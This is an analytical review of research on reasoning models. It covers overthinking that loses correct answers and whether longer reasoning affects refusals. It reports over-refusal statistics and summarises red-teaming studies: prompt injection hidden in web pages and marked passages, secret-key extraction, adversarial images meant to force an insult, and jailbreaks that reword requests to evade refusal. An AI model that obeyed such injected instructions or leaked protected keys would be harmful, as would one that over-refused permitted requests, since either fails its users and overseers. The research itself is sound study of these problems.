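The oracle's gain measures the benefit of hindsight. Without it, someone deciding whether to stop a model at step $t$ needs to compare the commitment $\pi_t$, the probability that the model's current answer is correct, with the verdict $\Phi_t$, the probability that its eventual answer will be correct. Stopping raises expected accuracy only if $\pi_t$ is greater than $\Phi_t$.

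The difference between them follows from a short calculation. Let $Y$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the chain end at step $\tau$. At that point the current answer is the final answer, so $\pi_\tau = Y$. Adding up all the changes in the commitment from step $t$ onwards gives

$$Y - \pi_t = \sum_{s=t}^{\tau-1} (\pi_{s+1} - \pi_s)$$

At step $t$ nobody knows $Y$, but its expected value is the verdict. Taking expectations of both sides, given the text so far, and reversing the signs gives

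$$\pi_t - \Phi_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s=t}^{\tau-1} (\pi_{s+1} - \pi_s)\right]$$

The gap is thus the expected drop in answer quality if the model keeps reasoning, and a negative gap means an expected gain. If the current answer has a 75% chance of being right and the final one a 50% chance, the remaining reasoning will lower accuracy by 25 points on average, and stopping now avoids that loss. If the current answer has only a 25% chance, continuing raises accuracy by 25 points on average. The final answer has a 50% chance of being right in both cases, so that figure alone can't determine whether to stop.

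Tracking the probe's prediction over time doesn't help either. An exact forecast is a martingale, meaning it has no tendency to rise or fall, because it already accounts for any foreseeable change. The prediction of a perfect probe for final correctness would therefore stay level on average whether a chain was improving or spoiling its answer.

### Continuing from 379 right answers

Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. Each reasoning chain could run to 4,096 tokens, and they made the model give an answer every 512 tokens. For every chain that produced a correct answer within its first 2,048 tokens, they selected the first checkpoint with a correct answer, regardless of how the chain ended. This gave them 379 checkpoints, and they had the model generate four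 new continuations from each.

The forced answer was right at all of these points, so the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer estimates the gap. That share was 3.6% (95% interval 2.2% to 5.2%).

The losses behind that average were concentrated at a small share of the points. At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations kept the right answer. At the other 31, at least one continuation lost it, including 13 points where at least two did and three where all four did. Twelve of the 379 points came from chains that had originally ended with a wrong answer. New continuations from those 12 points ended with the right answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the rest.

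A larger sample suggests that these reversals come mostly from particular problems. Zhou and colleagues ran eight new chains on each of 367 problems from the three harder levels. Of the 2,936 chains, 100 (3.4%) had a right answer within the first 2,048 tokens but finished with a wrong one. If every problem carried the same risk, these 100 chains would have come from about 89 problems. They came from 57, and ten problems produced 40 of them. On most problems, then, this model almost never loses a correct answer by continuing, but on a handful it is roughly as likely to lose the answer as to keep it.

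The rate was similar in other models. It was 3.4% for a 7-billion-parameter version of the same model on the two hardest levels, and between 1.9% and 3.0% for four models from other families or trained with other methods. The 1.5B model's rate was 3.8% on OlympiadBench, where only 48.8% of its final answers were correct.

### Accuracy among the chains still running

Graphs of accuracy against reasoning length often show a decline, but many of them average only over the chains still running at each length. That group changes as chains finish, so the decline may not mean that models often abandon correct answers.

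Suppose four chains are running and three of them currently have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. Two of those three then finish. One of the two chains still running is right and the other is wrong, so accuracy among running chains falls to 50%, although no chain has changed its answer.

Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. Let $M(T)$ be the accuracy of forced answers at length $T$ among the chains that run at least that long, and let $A(T)$ be 1 for a chain whose forced answer at $T$ is right and 0 otherwise. For a later length $T'$,

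$$M(T') - M(T) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T') - A(T) \mid \tau \ge T']}_{\text{change within the same chains}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - \mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]}_{\text{change in which chains remain}}$$

In the example, the first term is zero and the second is −25 points. Only the first term measures the effect of the extra reasoning on the answers, because it compares each surviving chain with itself. The table gives the measured components on MATH-500, in percentage points. The first four rows cover 2,048 to 4,096 tokens.

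| Model | Change in accuracy among running chains | Within the same chains | From which chains remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

In every row, the chains that kept reasoning improved on balance. Accuracy among them fell only because the chains that finished early were more often right. The evidence is weaker for very long reasoning, where the 95% interval for the +7.9 runs from −4.4 to +21.8. Some chains may also have abandoned correct answers even where the balance is positive, because it counts gained answers minus lost ones.

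The same problem affects comparisons by final length, such as Gema and colleagues' ranking of replies in their natural set-up. When Zhou and colleagues sorted the 1.5B model's chains by length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens, but by only 2.4 points among chains that ended on their own. Most of the decline came from chains that reached the token limit without settling on an answer.

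It probably also explains part of a result in Caldarella and colleagues' paper. After a model first had the right answer, the probability that it still had it dropped to around 20% over about the next 100 steps. But the image-reasoning models' chains averaged only about 17 steps, so a chain still running 100 steps after its first right answer is very unusual and probably comes from a question the model was struggling with.

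*When More Thinking Hurts*, by a different group of Zhou and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing the same 60 competition problems at every budget. Whenever the model began to finish early, they appended the word "Wait" to make it continue. But the fall in accuracy after 12,000 tokens equals only about half a problem, and the test used one deterministic answer per problem at each budget.

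The study's counts of changed answers don't match its accuracy figures, and they are also inconsistent with their own definition. Each count is meant to include all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so a later starting point should give a smaller number. But the count of lost answers rises from 31 when it starts at 1,000 tokens to 83 when it starts at 16,000. Accuracy on GPQA falls from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, which is somewhat better evidence of net harm, though the drop is about five questions out of 198.

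### Lucky guesses among the forced answers

Choosing the first right answer with the answer key can reward luck, just as choosing the best layer afterwards can. If a model guesses independently ten times among four options, the probability that at least one guess is right is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$$

Suppose this model then makes one more guess as its final answer. It would have been right at some point and wrong at the end on about 71% of questions ($0.94 \times 0.75$). All of these are harmful overthinking by Caldarella and colleagues' definition. But the commitment and the verdict were both 25% accurate throughout, so the gap was zero and continuing did no harm.

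Real forced answers are much less random than this. Qwen3 wrote an average of 126 steps on GPQA's four-option questions, and 126 independent guesses would almost always include the right answer. But on 22% of the questions, none of the forced answers was right. The model tends to repeat the same wrong answer, so it is less likely to reach the right one by chance than the number of checks would suggest.

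Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck doesn't explain why models abandon right answers, mainly because models did so about twice as often on free-form questions as on multiple-choice ones. They suggest that a fixed list of options keeps the model's reasoning from drifting.

One weakness of the comparison is that the two formats use different questions. For the text-only models, the free-form questions all come from AIME2025 and the multiple-choice ones from GPQA. Qwen3 wrote about three times as many steps on AIME2025, so it had proportionally more chances to produce a right answer and then abandon it. Blind guessing can't explain the result on AIME2025, where the answers are whole numbers up to 999. But a model halfway through a problem may be considering only a few plausible answers, and it may choose the right one before it has a good reason to prefer it.

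They also repeated the analysis of one image-reasoning model with different random seeds and found that ranking the questions by the number of steps needed gave much the same order each time. Such a ranking can be stable simply because some questions need no reasoning and others are never solved, so its stability is weaker evidence about the questions on which the model's answer changes back and forth.

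*Conserved Verdicts* contains three more direct checks on luck:

- **Two right answers in a row.** The single-chain runs had 10 harmful cases among 367 for the 1.5B model and 9 among 262 for the 7B model. When Zhou and colleagues required the same right answer at two consecutive checkpoints, eight and three remained.
- **More frequent checks.** In both of the extra harmful cases that appeared when they halved the spacing to 256 tokens, the model had held the right answer so briefly that the wider spacing had missed it.
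- **Repeated forced answers.** At the 12 points from chains that had originally ended wrong, they sampled the immediate answer 16 times. It was right 80% of the time on average, and every time at four of the points, but only 38% of the time at two of them.

Some lost answers were therefore never reliable, particularly in the 7B model. But the model would have reliably given the right answer at most of the 12 points, so luck explains less than half of the losses there.

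### Counting without forced answers

In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) instead looked for right answers in the text that the model wrote, which avoids counting guesses produced by forcing it to answer. They used the same 1.5B model and the same 500 maths problems. They classified some errors by hand, adjusted GPT-5's instructions until it agreed with the human labels more than 95% of the time, and then had it classify all the errors. In 19 of its 72 errors, the model had reached the right solution without settling on it. Those 19 cases are 3.8% of all the problems, very close to the rate that Zhou and colleagues found with forced answers.

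Lotfi and colleagues then quantized the model, storing most of its weights in three bits instead of 16. It now made 265 errors, and in 139 of them, or 28% of all problems, it had already reached a correct solution. The average chain grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. The low rate is therefore not fixed for a given model or set of problems. Moderate compression doesn't seem to raise it, since Zhou and colleagues found the usual rate of about 3% in 4-bit and 8-bit versions of their models.

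*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the state of the solution throughout a chain of reasoning. A language model labels each step as an operation, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or rejecting one. A program then applies these operations to a tree that records what the reasoning has established, and checks whether any branch contains a complete and correct solution.

Qwen3-8B was tested on logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic), planning problems such as stacking blocks (PlanBench), and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The table covers runs that ended in a wrong answer or ran out of tokens.

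| Task | Failed runs that had held a correct solution | Of these, gave a wrong answer | Of these, ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 17.3% | 13.4% | 67.2% |
| 24 Game | 30.8% | 54.3% | 34.1% |
| PlanBench | 14.8% | 77.2% | 0.7% |
| All three | 17.7% | – | – |

These figures are shares of failed runs, which makes them look larger than the rates above. About 30% of all runs failed on ZebraLogic and 74% on PlanBench, so runs that contained a solution but still failed make up about 5% of all runs on ZebraLogic and 11% on PlanBench. On ZebraLogic, most of these runs hit the limit of 8,192 tokens, and some might have finished correctly with a larger budget. Fewer than 1% of all ZebraLogic runs replaced a correct grid with a wrong answer.

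The program also finds a solution whether or not the model identified it as one. Continuing past a valid plan without identifying it is a different mistake from deciding on the right plan and then rejecting it.

### Why the rates differ

The rates are easier to compare as shares of all runs.

| Study | Model and test | How the study looked for right answers | Had a right answer but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
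| Zhou and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | Forced answer every 512 tokens | 3.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, OlympiadBench | Forced answer every 512 tokens | 3.8% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | Written text | 3.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, ZebraLogic | Written text | about 5% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, PlanBench | Written text | about 11% |
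| Caldarella and colleagues | Five image-reasoning models, average | Forced answer at every step | about 10% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3, GPQA | Forced answer at every step | 22.1% |
| Caldarella and colleagues | Qwen3, AIME2025 | Forced answer at every step | 33.3% |

Caldarella and colleagues' text-only models abandoned correct answers more often than their image-reasoning models did. So although images give a model more ways to go wrong, they can't explain why the study's rates are higher.

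The spacing of the checks matters more. A spacing of 512 tokens is about ten times the length of a typical reasoning step, so Caldarella and colleagues gave each chain far more opportunities to register a right answer. Many answers also change more than once. Forced answers went from right to wrong somewhere in 40 of the 1.5B model's 367 chains, but most of those chains had returned to the right answer by the end. More frequent checks can only raise the count of harmful cases, so a rate means little unless the spacing is also known. Zhou and colleagues tried no spacing finer than 256 tokens, so it is unknown how far the count would rise in these chains with a check at every step.

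Longer chains also raise the rate, though only slightly in the one direct test. Zhou and colleagues found harmful overthinking in 2.5% of a new set of chains from the 1.5B model when the limit was 4,096 tokens, and in 3.3% when it was 16,384.

The effect of question difficulty is harder to assess. The 1.5B model lost few right answers on OlympiadBench even though it failed half the problems, so hard questions don't always produce high loss rates. AIME would be a better comparison because both studies used it, but when Zhou and colleagues ran the 1.5B model on the 2024 problems, 88% of its chains hit the token limit and only 12 of 120 had a right answer early on. None of those 12 ended wrong, but with so few chains, the true loss rate could be as high as about 25%. The result neither confirms nor contradicts the 33% that Caldarella and colleagues found with other models on the 2025 problems.

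The two studies also measure different things. The 3.6 points estimate the average loss when a small model continues from a right answer. The oracle's gain counts every question on which at least one of many forced answers was right, so it includes answers that the model held only briefly or by chance, as well as real losses. To separate them, someone would have to take the early right answers that Caldarella and colleagues found, force each one repeatedly, and continue from it several times. Until someone does this, the Caldarella figures are best read as upper limits on these losses. The lower figures apply to models of up to eight billion parameters working on maths problems, and may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

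### What goes wrong after the right answer

To find out how models abandon correct answers, Caldarella and colleagues analysed 4,842 cases from the image-reasoning models. For each case, they gave another language model, Qwen3.6-35B, the reasoning up to the last point where the original model gave a correct answer when forced to answer, along with the reasoning that followed. Qwen3.6-35B had to choose misreading the image, miscalculation, or a logical error as the main cause.

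Misreading the image was a more common cause on tests that depend on seeing detail, and its share reached 74% for one model on MathVision. Logical errors were the most common cause on the more abstract MathVerse, where their share reached 71% for another model. Miscalculation's share ranged from 0% to 21%, and it was never the most common cause for any model on any test.

In one case, a model correctly counted six missing bricks in a wall, then looked at the right side again, decided that two were missing there, and changed its total to five. Its later arithmetic was correct, but it had miscounted the right side. In another case, the model was asked which animal would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It correctly answered krill, then switched to herring, even though its own explanation said that herring would increase.

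The share of logical errors is large partly because the category includes any change of answer that involves neither the image nor a calculation, including changes for which the model gives no reason. The judging model also had to choose a category even when the cause was unclear.

*When More Thinking Hurts* includes a manual analysis of 80 randomly chosen cases in which the model's answer went from right to wrong. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, for example, it reached the correct total of 220, then lowered it to 198 to correct for supposed double-counting. In 16 cases, it tried a second valid method but made a mistake in carrying it out. In the remaining 10, the reasoning became repetitive and the answer changed without a clear justification.

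These chains contained an added "Wait" wherever the model would have stopped, so the experiment may have prompted some of the changes of answer. The researchers also examined 312 chains that ran past 8,000 tokens without an added "Wait", and found a similar decline in accuracy with length. But that comparison ranks different problems by how much the model wrote, so the decline may only reflect longer chains on harder problems.

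Some evidence suggests that words of hesitation contribute to the losses. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the probability of 50 such words, including "wait", "but" and "alternatively", during generation. In the heavily compressed 1.5B model, errors that followed a correct solution fell by up to 58%. Lowering the probability of 50 random words did not reduce these errors.

The uncompressed model withstands doubt much better. At 96 of their 379 points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence in which the model says that it has made a mistake, that its answer is wrong and that it will redo the solution. Continuations from there ended right 95.8% of the time, compared with 94.8% without the sentence. (Naming a specific wrong answer misled the immediate forced answer far more often than the final one.)

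Checking an answer again also rarely overturns it. Li and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B repeated a check it had already made, it reached a different conclusion less than 5% of the time and wrongly rejected a complete, correct solution in under 1% of cases. In two thirds of the failed runs that had contained a correct solution, the model went on to make a new derivation that did not follow from its established results.

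## Whether thinking longer changes the decision to refuse

Reasoning gives a model time to consider a request before it replies, so many researchers expected longer reasoning to make models harder to misuse. OpenAI published early evidence for this in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues attacked two of the company's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much the models reasoned.

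Most of the tests had clear rules. In one, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker's goal was, for example, to make the model answer 42 or give the right answer plus one. Another test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. In most of these tests, the attacks' success rate approached zero as the models reasoned more, although nobody had trained the models to resist the attacks. The first small increase in reasoning sometimes helped the attacker, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's pattern.

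Part of the decline may come from the way Zaremba and colleagues plotted some results. When an automated attacker had up to 25 attempts and stopped at its first success, they measured the model's total computation across the attempts made. Runs without a success last longer, so they use more computation even if the model reasons no more about each prompt.

Their tests with human attackers avoid this problem, because the experimenters chose the level of reasoning in advance. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its rules on sexual content, illegal behaviour, extremism and self-harm, without knowing which of five levels they faced. The attackers found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the experimenters then tried each prompt at the other four.

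| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. The last row is harder to interpret because each level was tested on a different set of 80 prompts. The lowest level was tested only on prompts that had already worked against more reasoning, and these may have been the stronger ones.

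More reasoning also improved the model's replies when Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. But an automated attacker that could reword the requests freely succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. The attacker usually removed any sign of harmful intent, leaving a question the model could properly answer, but the grader still compared the reply with the original request. They argue that reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case but can't make up for a vague or missing rule. None of their tasks measured over-refusal, so greater caution toward all requests may explain part of the improvement.

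### Open models and the limits of extra computation

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar division in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They stopped the reasoning at budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens and added the word "Wait" if a model tried to finish early. As the budget grew, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. It also protected a secret key in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from 60%. But refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

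The prompts may explain the difference. In the first two tests, the prompts told the model what to ignore or protect, and longer reasoning gave it more chance to apply that instruction. A harmful request comes with no such instruction, so the model has to judge for itself whether the request breaks a rule.

When Wu and colleagues graded the chain of thought instead of the reply, longer reasoning lowered scores on harmful requests by 20 to 40%. This drop is largely due to the grading method, which failed a chain if it contained harmful material anywhere. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of introducing such material, a chain of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of containing some, and a chain of 16,000 tokens has an 80% chance. The model may still refuse in its reply, so a lower score does not mean that its decision has reversed. The harmful material matters mainly if users can read the reasoning,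 or if the model can act through other software while it reasons.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust. They tested three image-reading models with little, moderate or extensive training on attacked images. Each test image contained text meant to take over the reply, and the attacker also adjusted the pixels to make the model write a particular insult. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore the text and measured the attacker's loss, which rises as the insult becomes less probable. After 300 rounds of adjustment, the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 in the most robust model, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 in the middle one. In the least robust model, the attack succeeded despite the instruction.

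The same pattern appeared in a model that reasons about images. Longer reasoning did little for its accuracy on pictures altered to mislead it until its image-processing part was trained to resist such changes. On a picture of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's distinctive snout 28 times in its reasoning and answered correctly. The original model mentioned the snout four times, wrote that it was absent, and answered incorrectly.

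Resisting altered images is a different task from refusing a harmful request in plain text, so this is only indirect evidence about refusal. If the pattern carries over, reasoning would improve safety least in the models that are least safe without it.

### Predicting a refusal from the first token

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) ask in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* whether reasoning plays much part in a model's decision to refuse. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Most of the harmful prompts are jailbreaks, and many of the harmless ones look dangerous, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. A final reply counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers labeled it as one.

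Ri and colleagues trained a probe to predict this result from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The probe scored 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Its balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and compliant replies equal weight, was 76 to 88%. A classifier given only the first word did no better than chance for three of the models and scored 0.60 for GPT-OSS-20B. The probe's signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end, so it seems to form as the model finishes processing the prompt.

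To follow the signal through the reasoning, Ri and colleagues compared the internal states of runs that ended in refusal with those of runs that ended in compliance:

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t) \rVert^2}{V(t)}$$

Here $\mu_R(t)$ and $\mu_C(t)$ are the average states of the two groups at point $t$ in the reasoning, and $V(t)$ is the total variation within the groups. In all nine models examined this way, the separation started high, dropped in the middle and rose again at the end. The drop may only mean that the middle states contain a lot of information about the particular request, which adds variation unrelated to refusal.

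An outcome can be predictable before the model has decided it. The answer to a simple sum, for example, is predictable before anyone works it out, but the calculation still produces it. Ri and colleagues accept this point and note that some requests are clear enough to judge at once.

The probe also can't distinguish between runs of the same prompt that begin with the same token. The internal state at that token is the same, so the prediction is too, even if one run ends in refusal and the other in compliance. Suppose 80% of prompts always produce the same outcome, while for the other 20% the later reasoning decides, with refusal and compliance equally likely. The best possible predictor working from the first token would still be right 90% of the time. The probe's accuracy therefore leaves room for reasoning to decide a sizable minority of cases.

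### How much changes after the first fifth

Ri and colleagues therefore tested the reasoning itself. They generated eight chains for each prompt, cut each one after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final replies from each cut. If $q$ is the share of those eight replies that are refusals, the continuation variance is the average over chains of

$$4q(1 - q)$$

The measure is 0 if all eight replies agree and 1 if they split evenly. If a fair coin decided each reply, the measure would average 0.875, because eight tosses often split unevenly. The measured values were already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning, and then fell further.

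An average close to 0.2 could mean that nearly every cut chain leans about 94 to 6 toward one outcome, or that 23% of them are evenly split between outcomes and the rest are completely settled. In the second case, the later reasoning would again decide a minority of requests.

The replies were also forced answers, because the model had to reply from shortened reasoning. Continuation variance measures how consistent those replies are with each other, not whether they match the reply the full reasoning would produce. If a model complied all eight times after 20% of its reasoning and refused all eight times at the end, the variance would be zero at both points. The distinction between commitment and verdict therefore applies to refusals too.

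Ri and colleagues provide better evidence by directly comparing replies with and without reasoning. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt in each mode and recorded whether most were refusals. Turning reasoning on left the result unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of request. It did not reduce both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any model. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more likely to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. Extra loops had a better effect in Azizi and colleagues' tests of looped models, usually widening the refusal gap.

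In the first three models, reasoning thus reversed some correct refusals and corrected some mistaken ones. Up to 30% of labels changed, which is also hard to reconcile with Ri and colleagues' description of the reasoning as largely an after-the-fact justification. Their results support the narrower conclusion that reasoning changes a fair number of individual decisions without making the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

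Ri and colleagues forced the models to reason past their natural stopping point by blocking the token that ends the reasoning. Refusal rates changed little further, so most of the change had occurred before that point.

### Hesitation in the written reasoning

In a chain of thought, a model can seem to lean toward refusing, then toward helping, and back again. To test whether these shifts affect the final reply, Ri and colleagues had three other language models label every sentence as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of chains contained at least one change of stance. For each change, the researchers sampled 100 final replies from the reasoning just before it and 100 from the reasoning after it.

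Between 71 and 92% of the changes of stance had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the replies already had the same outcome. When a change did have an effect, it nearly always moved the replies in the direction the text suggested.

The models differed in how often their hesitation mattered.

| Model | Changes of stance per chain | Changes that shifted the outcome | Share that mattered |
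|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B changed stance least often, but its changes were the most likely to affect the reply. The labels contain some noise, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences. A mislabelled sentence can look like a change of stance that never happened, which would make hesitation seem less important than it is.

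### Reminders to think about safety

If models reason poorly about safety by default, a prompt might help. Ri and colleagues tried three methods that insert safety reminders into the reasoning. The simplest starts the chain of thought with "Let's think about safety first." The table shows its effect, with refusal gaps derived from the two error rates.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance, with reminder | Over-refusal, with reminder | Refusal gap, with reminder |
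|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.071 | 68.2% | 13.5% | 0.183 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.082 | 30.7% | 49.1% | 0.202 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.142 | 31.9% | 71.9% | −0.038 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.286 | 22.5% | 48.8% | 0.287 |

With the reminder, Phi-4-Reasoning refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. For Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts widened, but this doesn't show that their judgment improved. Suppose a model ranks requests by how suspicious they look and refuses everything above some threshold. If it initially refused very little, lowering the threshold would raise both refusal rates and widen the gap for a while, even though the ranking stayed the same.

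Six methods that retrain the models gave similar results, and none lowered both error rates in any of the four models. One method, ThinkSafe, cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. The reminders also tended to reduce how often a model changed its stance, so they seem to have made the models more cautious from the start instead of prompting them to weigh each request.

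### When the choice of chain decides the outcome

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, give the best evidence that a model's reasoning can determine whether it refuses. They studied Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, using 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies for each chain. A judge scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and specific help).

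If the prompt alone determines the outcome, replies that share a chain of thought should vary as much as replies from different chains. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the average standard deviations for the two groups.

| Model | All replies to a prompt | Replies that share a chain |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
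| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this fall would appear even if the chain had no influence. Suppose a model fully complies in one of 25 replies, five from each of five chains, and refuses in the rest. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.196. Within chains, it is 0.4 for the chain with the complying reply and zero for the other four, which averages 0.08. That is a fall of 59%, although the complying reply could have come from any chain. The falls of 38 to 49% in the first three models are therefore weak evidence of influence by themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B's fall of 93% is too large to explain this way.

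Individual prompts provide much clearer evidence. On one borderline question, GPT-OSS-20B gave ten replies after each of five reasoning chains. It answered every time after two of the chains and refused every time after the other three. This split would almost never occur if each reply were an independent coin toss. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 prompts with this kind of pattern in each of two models, GPT-OSS-20B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

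They used 32 such prompts for each model to find where in the chain the outcome becomes fixed. After each sentence of the chain, they had the model write the rest of its reasoning and its reply ten times. The outcome was usually fixed early in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often by the first sentence, but became fixed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

Openings with almost the same meaning could lead R1-Distill-Llama-8B to different outcomes. On one request for help with fraud, an opening that described another person asking the question scored 0.00, with the model refusing in all 15 runs. An opening in which the model began working on the question scored 0.98. The same two openings scored 0.13 and 1.00 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1's writing, so they may have picked up the same association between an opening phrase and what usually follows it. Yamaguchi and colleagues did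 not test this explanation directly.

Removing a refusal direction from the internal states made all four models more compliant. But the edit applied to every token of the prompt, the reasoning and the reply, so it can't show where the models decide whether to refuse. It also typically reduced scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5 to 30%.

### How the findings fit together

The two studies mostly describe different requests. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues ran their sentence-by-sentence test only on prompts where the model was undecided. Such prompts are a minority for GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt in the test had a standard deviation of at least 0.43, but the average over all prompts was 0.045, so at most about one prompt in ten could have been that undecided. So a probe can predict most refusals from the first token even if reasoning settles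 the rest.

The results for the models that imitate DeepSeek-R1 fit Ri and colleagues' finding that little changes after the first fifth of the reasoning. But they are evidence against the idea that the model has always decided before it starts to write. When the model is undecided about a prompt, the random choice of an opening sentence can determine whether it refuses. The reasoning can therefore affect the decision, but it isn't careful deliberation, since a slight change of wording can turn a refusal into full compliance.

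The results for GPT-OSS-20B are harder to reconcile. Its decisions on undecided prompts formed gradually, yet its forced replies were already consistent after a fifth of the reasoning. Either the selection of prompts or the difference in method could explain this. Ri and colleagues made the model reply at once, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues let it continue reasoning, and its immediate reply may be consistent even when further reasoning would change it. Running both procedures on the same prompts would show which explanation is right.

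Training may also explain why GPT-OSS-20B decides gradually and why its hesitation has a greater effect. OpenAI trained it to reason about written safety policies and rewarded it for the result, while the other models in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study learned mainly by imitating a larger model. However, GPT-OSS-20B is also larger than the other three, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of training. Neither study rules out a sudden loss of refusal in the last few tokens before the reply, which other researchers have observed in some models.

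### Refusal by effort setting in recent models

All of these experiments used small open models or OpenAI's models from 2024. Developers could show whether the results apply to their current models by publishing refusal rates at each effort setting, but the system cards (safety reports published with new models) from September 2026 are of little help.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results with and without safety instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The table covers single requests in seven languages. "Harmful replies" is the share of harmful requests that the model gave some help with.

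| Model | Harmful replies, no system prompt | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Harmful replies, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

The card doesn't break these rates down by effort. For models that let users turn reasoning off, Anthropic combines the results from both modes, which could hide a large difference. A model that replied safely 99% of the time with reasoning and 94% without it would score 96.5% if the two modes had equal weight. Fable 5.1 always reasons, so its figures can't be used to compare the two modes.

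The system prompt, by contrast, cut Fable 5.1's harmful replies by a factor of 11 while adding few mistaken refusals. Many of the flagged replies refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict, and many of these replies also discouraged the activity.

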